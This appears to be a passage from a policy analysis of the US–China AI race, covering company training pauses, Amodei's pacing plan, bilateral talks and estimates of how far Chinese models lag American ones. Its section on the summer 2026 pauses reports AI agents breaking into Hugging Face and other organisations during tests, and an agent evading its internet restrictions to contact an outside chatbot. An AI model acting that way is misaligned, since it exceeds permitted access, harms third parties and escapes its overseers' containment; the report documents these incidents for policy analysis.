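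Most of this evidence shows that China wants to be a leader in AI and that some of its companies want to build AGI, not that the Chinese state has started a crash programme to build it first. Chan does compare a Chinese programme to the Manhattan Project, but that programme is for semiconductors, and he says American restrictions on Huawei and on AI chips greatly accelerated it. Fear clearly changed Chinese policy in this case, but it was fear of being cut off from foreign technology.

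The distinction matters much more for diplomacy than for an American company deciding whether to slow down. Chinese developers have stayed six or seven months behind without a national sprint towards AGI. If the company slowed down, they would narrow the gap just by keeping their present pace, provided they could do so without American models to learn from. In negotiations, a government that mainly wants better factories and its own chips gives up less by accepting limits on the most powerful systems than one racing to build them.

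### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

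A second round followed in September. After an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, and resume training only when it was confident in its extra safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

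OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to pause parts of their training are better evidence than any statement of intent, because the companies gave something up without an agreement with China. A two-week pause is more than a quarter of the time a company typically spends at the top of Epoch's index, but it is very short compared with China's lag. Between July and mid-September, while the two companies had parts of their training paused, newer American models pushed Moonshot's Kimi K3 down Artificial Analysis's list. Pauses of a few weeks evidently did not let Chinese developers overtake American ones.

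They are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger it only expected. By then, the companies' models had already attacked other people's computers, and carrying on as before would probably have brought legal and commercial trouble. Both companies also continued some of their work.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace of development across the industry. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models became critically capable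 could greatly reduce the risk.

He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, and he ruled out a halt to training. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" asks governments to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing a little differently, as controlling when developers in a given country build AI above a set level of capability. It suggests that domestic rules may have to come before an international agreement.

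Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law prevented this. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same. Evaluators can catch a company breaking its promises, but hosting them barely slows the company down. Anthropic put off the part of the plan that would slow it down until its competitors had agreed to slow down too, much as its February policy would suggest.

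Amodei's essay is also a plan for keeping China behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. He also wanted an end to unauthorised distillation, and a democratic lead "as large as possible". In January he had called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. He argues that if China has to slow down too, American companies could do so without the United States losing its lead.

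In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how large the lead would have to be, in which capabilities, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

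Beijing's first reaction was hostile. The *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to competition from cheap Chinese models. This is an example of the security dilemma, and Amodei made it worse by asking for both restraint and tighter restrictions on China in the same essay. A Chinese official who read both requests had little reason to believe that safety was his main aim.

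In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If Amodei is right, China is not a good reason to reject the law. Mowshowitz also reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

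### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, had urged the two sides to discuss how to moderate the speed of development. The talks and the warning channel don't slow development, but they could make each government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

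The talks have since become a little more specific. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would help both sides with safety without giving away much capability. Bessent added that the countries would keep competing and should have "no illusions" about their differences.

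Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a less specific account, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Both accounts appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The new American rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect the same day, and Beijing had already threatened countermeasures. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

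A deal on speed would be much harder. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A threat might get Beijing to negotiate, but it would also confirm the Chinese view that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. China can also make threats of its own, such as restricting rare earths.

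### Slowing down without a deal

ChinaTalk considers how Chinese AI would fare if the United States slowed down alone in either of two ways. In one, American companies keep working at full speed but wait longer to release each new model. Suppose that learning from American models gives Chinese developers about six months of progress. If the Americans delay each release by six months, the Chinese lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap hardly changes or might even widen.

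The other way is to limit the compute that companies may use, or how far they may let AI automate their research. This would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would fall back less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for Beijing.

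The estimate of six months is uncertain, and the argument for delaying releases is weaker if Chinese developers get much of their help from theft, published research or gossip, which delays wouldn't stop. Delaying releases also wouldn't prevent accidents inside a company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the break-in. Limits on compute and automated research would address that danger more directly, but they would also reduce the lead somewhat.

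## How far behind Chinese models are

Published estimates of how far Chinese models trail US models vary, though most arguments about slowing down assume a gap of about six months. Estimates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, range from about two months to about eight. Much of the spread comes from the choice of test, and some comes from comparing different groups of models.

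### Looking back and looking forward

An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, measured the lag on 17 benchmarks in spring 2026. It compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Each benchmark has a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later.

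In January 2025, those 4.3 months were the backward-looking lag, meaning the age of the American capability that R1 had just matched. They were also the forward-looking lag as of September 2024, meaning the time followers would need to catch up with o1-preview, but nobody could know that until R1 appeared. Governments usually care more about the forward-looking lag because they want to know, for example, when China will have a model as good as Claude Mythos. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese equivalent about six months after each American advance, which is a forecast that the next lag will resemble the last one.

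Forward-looking data also understate the lag for recent models, because the average leaves out thresholds that followers haven't matched yet. If American models passed ten thresholds six months ago and followers have matched four of them, those four lags are all shorter than six months. The other six will be longer, but they can't be included yet. The LessWrong analysis avoids this problem by dating each lag to the follower's release.

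The two lags can differ considerably. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months and 8 ECI points behind since January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a follower that matches the leader of four months ago might need about seven months to gain 8 points and reach the leader's present level. The four-month figure was probably shorter because American scores had just risen unusually fast.

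### What a difference in score means

The US government tests Chinese models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each AI model has a capability, *θ*, and each task has a difficulty, *δ*. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, depend only on the difference between them:

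odds = exp(*θ* − *δ*)

If an AI model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its odds of solving the task are 1, or a 50 per cent chance. CAISI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, in this case from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converts the capabilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving any given task.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times DeepSeek's (3 to the power of 2.3). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80 per cent of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. DeepSeek's odds are then 4 divided by 12.5, or 0.32, so it solves the task about 24 per cent of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time, DeepSeek succeeds about 89 per cent of the time.

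The gap between Chinese and American models barely shows on easy tests. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek solved 96 or 97 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved between 96 and 100 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek scored an estimated 32 per cent against 71. The hacking scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a challenge are about five times DeepSeek's. Averages like these understate the difference on any one task, because a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can.

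CAISI estimates the gap in months by plotting scores against release dates and fitting one line through the successive best American models and another through the Chinese ones. The American line is roughly eight months ahead. DeepSeek V4 Pro also performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's score has a margin of error of 28 points. American scores had risen by about 460 points in those eight months, so that margin equals only about half a month of progress, which matters far less than disagreements about which tests to use.

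On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found a longer lag because it added tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including some that aren't public. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

### General capability

Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries covers the longest period. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's ECI score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averages seven months and has ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

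A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 on the index. The best Chinese models of the next four months, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all scored between 144.6 and 145.3, so the lag grew by about a month every month. CAISI and its British counterpart usually measure the lag when a Chinese model is new, which tends to give a shorter one.

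CAISI's results for the same period were less favourable to China. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the ECI, though within the margin of error. In CAISI's tests, it did better than Opus 4 in mathematics but worse on agentic tasks, which require a model to work through many steps. On one software engineering benchmark, it solved 56 per cent of the problems, while Opus 4 solved 67 per cent. An index that gives more weight to agentic tasks will show a longer lag for this model.

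The next leading Chinese model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

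Much of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six between April and June may have come from a change in CAISI's method. CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas, and added a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. On the eight benchmarks that CAISI reported for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, GLM-5.2 scored about 7 percentage points higher on the hacking challenges and within about 2 points of DeepSeek on everything else, including slightly lower on PortBench. Two models with such similar results probably didn't differ by four months of American progress, which is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

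### Hacking ability

Governments have tested hacking more thoroughly than any other skill. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

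The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The longer figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier in hacking when it came out. UK AISI has more confidence in the separate tasks because there are more of them. The simulations are closer to a real attack, although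 nobody defends the networks and a model can set off alarms without penalty.

UK AISI also warned that the result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, before that jump.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest American models. In "The Last Ones", a multi-step cyberattack test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models managed six and seven. The gap with the American models was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks.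 The best American models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

The assessment doesn't state a lag in months, so McGuire's attribution to it of a lag of about six months is approximate. That figure also fits poorly with the earlier results. If GLM-5.2 matched models from February and Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, then in mid-July K3 was at most a little over five months behind. The most likely explanation is that the tests differed, since UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone, and that estimate has a wide margin of error.

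In August Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3. In the company's own tests, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known weaknesses, but trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 16 October finding that, on its index combining several hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

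Tom's Hardware described this as a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. That confuses the two kinds of lag, because GLM-5.3 matched models from early in the year, and nobody knows how long Z.ai will need to match Opus 5.5.

### Percentages and league tables

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the Chinese shortfall on LiveBench, 3 per cent in October 2026, looks very different from all of these. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the shortfall had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, when GLM-5.2 took first place in agentic coding.

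But converting a percentage into months requires knowing how hard the tasks are. If the leader solves 50 per cent of them, a follower that scores 3 per cent less solves 48.5 per cent, and the two are practically equal. If the leader solves 99 per cent, the follower solves about 96 per cent, and the leader's odds of success are four times as high. On CAISI's scale, the first gap is about 11 points and the second is more than 250.

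The Artificial Analysis index can't show whether the gap between Chinese and American models widened between June and late November, because the firm changed the index in between. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives June scores of 51 for GLM-5.2 and 60 for Claude Fable 5, a gap of 9 points. In late November the gap between the best Chinese and American models was 18 points. By then the firm had added, among other changes, a test of how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models do slightly worse. The best Chinese score in November was 47, four points lower than GLM-5.2's in June, even though Chinese models had improved since then.

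The June figures are still useful on their own. GLM-5.2 matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, the shortest lag anyone outside Z.ai found for GLM-5.2. CAISI put the lag at about six months.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap is larger on private tests than on public ones. In the LessWrong analysis, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. Its explanation is that developers of open-weight models leave some test questions in their training data, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on a particular test. CAISI's results are consistent with this explanation. GLM-5.2 was only about 4 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but about 18 points behind on the private PortBench. However,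 PortBench is also harder, and harder tests show larger gaps anyway, so these results don't prove the explanation.

Private tests may also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing. CAISI avoids this by running the published weights on its own rented servers. OpenAI also had some access to the material in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have inflated American scores. But *how far behind are open models* suggests that the lag in everyday work is probably even longer than private tests show, because large American companies learn more from paying customers and care less about benchmarks. It acknowledges that its data do little to support this.

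Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. This has made little difference since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. From then on, the LessWrong analysis found nearly the same results when it counted only Chinese open-weight models. Before then, American open-weight models were ahead of Chinese ones, so the Chinese lag was longer than the open-weight lag. The comparison may now become less reliable if Alibaba and others keep their best models private, because the best open-weight model could then understate how good Chinese AI is.

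American companies also have models that the public can't use, and leaving them out makes the lag look shorter. In April CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with publicly released models, but its July assessment included the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57, so including Mythos Preview nearly doubled the gap. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders know less about them.

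The lag may be shorter than measured for someone who wants to misuse a model. Commercially available American models have filters that block many hacking requests, but CAISI ran its capability tests with those filters off. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards.

None of these lags accounts for price either. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. A customer with a fixed budget might find that the Chinese model isn't behind. DeepSeek's price advantage is smaller compared with a small American model. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on CAISI's scale, close to DeepSeek's 800, and DeepSeek cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more, depending on the benchmark.

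Almost every tester has some interest in the result. DeepSeek and Z.ai gave their own models the shortest lags. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) led with the 3 per cent figure, the most flattering available. CAISI belongs to the department that administers the chip controls, and a long lag makes those controls look successful. Yet CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, which raised the model's scores by 5 to 10 per cent. In hacking, CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Their agreement is some evidence that CAISI doesn't tilt its results against Chinese models, though the two institutes work together and so aren't fully independent.

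Public criticism of CAISI's method has been fairly minor. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores differ from the official ones. CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 63 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 79, while the benchmark's organisers scored them at about 69 and 85. CAISI says it averages the results differently. Both American models scored about 6 points lower under its method, so the difference doesn't obviously favour the United States, but CAISI's 46 per cent for DeepSeek isn't directly comparable with official scores for American models.

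There are more serious reasons for caution. CAISI's formula treats capability as a single number, although DeepSeek V4 Pro is nearly level with GPT-5.5 in school mathematics and far behind it in hacking. CAISI also chose to give every field equal weight, but someone who cared mainly about mathematics would reasonably give it more. Outsiders can't see PortBench, so they can't check one of the tests on which the Chinese models did worst.

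### Whether the lag has grown since 2023

These are the main estimates in order of date. Most describe a new Chinese model, and the months refer to the backward-looking lag.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, ECI | 14 |
| January 2025 | *how far behind are open models* | DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview | 4.3 |
| January–September 2025 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–10 |
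| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 3 |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | DeepSeek-V3.2 and o3, ECI | About 7.5 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| April 2026 | UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, separate hacking tasks | 5 |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 |
| Spring 2026 | *how far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
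| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, four fields | 6 |
| June 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6–7 |

Chinese models' lag has shrunk overall since 2023. Chinese developers took fourteen months to surpass GPT-4 but only about four to match o1-preview. This early drop is the only large change in the table that is hard to doubt. The table's estimates jump around, mainly because the tests change from row to row.

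The trend since January 2025 is less clear. In the LessWrong analysis, the lag was shortest then and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks, a result made more convincing because the two sets have no tests in common. Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models also shows a rise, from three months and 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in May 2026, but individual ECI scores have errors of several points, so this could easily be noise. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from between six and ten months to between four and seven. CAISI's estimate also fell, from eight months to six, but that decline is doubtful because the method changed.

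The timing of releases limits the precision of these estimates. If a tester finds that a Chinese model is slightly worse than Opus 4.6, they have to match it with an older model, perhaps Opus 4.5, which adds more than two months to the estimated lag. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore means very little. Current evidence suggests that the lag has mostly been between four and eight months since early 2025, with no trend clear enough to distinguish from the differences between tests. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours estimate a lag of six to seven months for late 2026, which is in the upper half of that range.

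The lag may be starting to grow. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on UK AISI's separate tasks in June, and GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index in October. An increase would make sense if Chinese developers had trouble matching the jump American models made in April, but the two figures come from different tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put open-weight models three to six months behind in September. Tom's Hardware also suggests that chip rules and defences against distillation could increase the lag to nine months, but no one has yet measured a lag of that length for the autumn's models.

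Under Epoch AI's method, delays at Chinese companies can lengthen the lag even if no American company releases anything. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are both late, whether the lag passes eight months in 2027 will depend on DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers.

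## When a lead grows, holds or closes

Chinese developers have mostly stayed four to eight months behind since early 2025, by the measurements in "How far behind Chinese models are". The American lead could still be compounding, because the capability gap can grow while the lag in months stays the same. How the gap changes depends on how much being ahead helps the leader and how easily the follower can learn from the leader.

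### The same lag with a larger gap

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one always six months behind the other. While both gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the follower is 7 points behind. If both speed up to 28 points a year, the follower is still six months behind, but the gap is now 14 points. The gap in points grew only because both developers sped up, so the lead hasn't compounded.

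Progress has run at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A six-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of 3 points and now means a gap of 7.

The gap in points and the lag in months can move in opposite directions. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 scored 3 points below GPT-4 Turbo, then the best American model, and American models had passed its score fourteen months earlier. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 5 points below Claude Fable 5, but American models had passed its score only a little over four months earlier. The lag had shrunk by about two-thirds while the measured gap had grown. These scores have margins of error of several points, though, so the true gap may not have grown.

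The lag matters most to someone who needs time to repair software before a rival can attack it. When two models compete directly for the same customer or target, the gap matters more, because it determines how much more often the better model succeeds.

One way to forecast either measure is to extend past trends. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to the ECI scores of the best American and Chinese models. The Chinese line was about six months behind in July 2026 and never caught up. It would reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after that model came out. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the same method projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. Extending trends assumes that the size of the gap doesn't affect either side's progress, which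 would be false if a lead compounds.

### An equation for the gap

A simple equation can include that dependence. It is an illustration with invented values, not a forecast. Call the gap *G*, in ECI points:

yearly change in *G* = *d* + *fG* − *cG*

The growth difference, *d*, is how many more points a year the leader would gain than the follower if the gap affected neither of them. The feedback strength, *f*, is how much each point of lead adds to the leader's speed advantage. The catch-up strength, *c*, is how much of the gap the follower closes each year by learning from, copying or buying from the leader.

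Suppose the growth difference is 7 points a year, feedback is 0.5, catch-up is 1.5 and the gap is 7 points. Over a year, the growth difference adds 7 points to the gap and feedback adds 3.5, while catch-up removes 10.5. The gap therefore stays at 7 points, or six months at today's pace. The catch-up strength of 1.5 is a yearly rate, so the follower closes about an eighth of the gap each month, while the leader reopens it by the same amount.

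In this example, the follower could be gaining 3.5 points a year from its own work and 10.5 from the leader, while the leader gains 10.5 from its own work and 3.5 from feedback. Both would improve by 14 points a year, but three-quarters of the follower's progress would come from the leader. So a follower can depend heavily on the leader and still have a steady lag, much as Chris McGuire describes China's position.

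If catch-up is stronger than feedback, the gap settles at

*G* = *d* / (*c* − *f*)

which here is 7 divided by 1, or 7 points. If the gap is smaller than that, the follower has less to learn from the leader and falls back. If it is larger, the follower has more to learn and gains ground.

If a government halves catch-up to 0.75, perhaps by stopping distillation and chip smuggling, the ceiling on the gap rises fourfold to 28 points, but the gap takes years to get near it. After one year the gap is about 11.6 points, or ten months of progress at 14 points a year. The follower's progress first drops from 14 points a year to 8.75, then recovers as the widening gap gives it more to copy.

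If catch-up falls to 0.5, the same as the strength of feedback, the gap grows by 7 points every year with no ceiling. The lead compounds without limit only if catch-up is below 0.5, because the gap then grows by more each year than the year before.

| Catch-up strength | What happens to the gap | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Stays at 7 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
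| 0.75 | Rises towards 28 points | 11.6 | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | Grows by 7 points a year | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| 0.25 | Compounds | 16.9 | 46.1 | 94.2 |

After a year, a gap with a ceiling of 28 points is only about 2.4 points smaller than a gap with no ceiling, a difference within the error of the scores. If the Chinese lag grows to ten or twelve months in 2027, the increase would be just as consistent with a lead that later levels off as with one that compounds, though American officials may conclude that the lead has begun to compound.

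The equation also gives the effect of a pause on the lead. In the first example, if the leader gives up half of its 7-point lead to do safety work, the lead recovers from 3.5 points to 5.7 within a year, because a follower that is close behind has less to copy. If catch-up is 0.25 instead, and the leader gives up the same 3.5 points, its lead a year later is 4.5 points smaller than it would have been without the pause. The loss from a pause therefore grows over time only if feedback is stronger than catch-up.

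Some people fear a point of no return, beyond which a follower can never catch up. The equation has one if feedback exceeds catch-up and the follower would otherwise improve faster than the leader. If the follower's own work gains it 2 points a year more than the leader's, and feedback exceeds catch-up by 0.25, the point of no return is a lead of 8 points (2 ÷ 0.25). A lead of 7 points then closes, and a lead of 9 grows forever.

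### What the present lag can't reveal

Very different values can produce the same steady gap. With a growth difference of 1.75 points, feedback of 0.5 and catch-up of 0.75, the gap also settles at 7 points. But halving catch-up to 0.375 would put it below feedback, so the lead would compound. In the earlier example, halving it only made the gap settle at a higher level. A government that knows only the current gap can't tell whether halving catch-up would make the lead compound or settle at a higher level.

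Measured growth rates combine a company's own advances with whatever it learned from its rivals. scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 ECI points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Anthropic was gaining 25, or about 18 without Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have improved faster than OpenAI because it had better ideas of its own, or because it had more to copy.

Researchers could learn more from how the gap changes after a sudden event, such as a new chip rule or a leader's decision to keep its best model private. If the gap soon returned to its old size, that would suggest strong catch-up. Researchers would still have to separate the event's effect from everything else that happened that year.

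More chips may let a leader run more experiments ("How a chip advantage becomes a model advantage"), and better models may speed up the research of whoever has them ("Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead"). A lead may also attract investment and talent ("Whether money, electricity and researchers favour the leader"). Copying helps the follower ("What distillation of American models contributes").

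The equation also simplifies a lot. It treats each country as one developer and capability as one number, and it assumes smooth progress, when companies release models in jumps. It assumes that a follower twice as far behind learns twice as much, but one that is very far behind may lack the chips or experience to use what it sees. It keeps feedback and catch-up fixed, though both can change from year to year. It leaves out the possibility that companies try harder when they are ahead or behind.

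### Who tries harder

Economists have studied that question since the early 1980s, mostly with models of two firms racing for a patent. *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the possible answers with two terms from earlier work. Under "increasing dominance" the leader tries harder and tends to stay ahead, while under "action-reaction" the follower tries harder and the lead tends to change hands. In the equation, extra effort by the leader would work like feedback and extra effort by the follower like catch-up.

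At the extreme, a tiny head start can decide a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) works out when this happens. In its first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and both firms gain experience at the same pace, so a firm that starts a day late stays a day behind. The patent is valuable enough to justify research by one firm but not by both. If both kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where research is profitable even against a rival, and the follower would then have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower gives up at once, even though it might have won by luck.

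This result holds only if the follower cannot jump ahead. In another of their models, the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. A lucky follower can make the preliminary invention first and become the leader, so the follower may have reason to stay in the race.

Delays in seeing what a rival is doing can also keep a follower in the race. In the third model, a firm can advance one step at a time, or pay more than twice as much to advance two. A follower one step behind will sometimes advance two steps, hoping to catch up before the leader notices, provided the finish isn't too far off. A follower two steps behind drops out. If the delay is half as long, the follower competes only when it is half as far behind.

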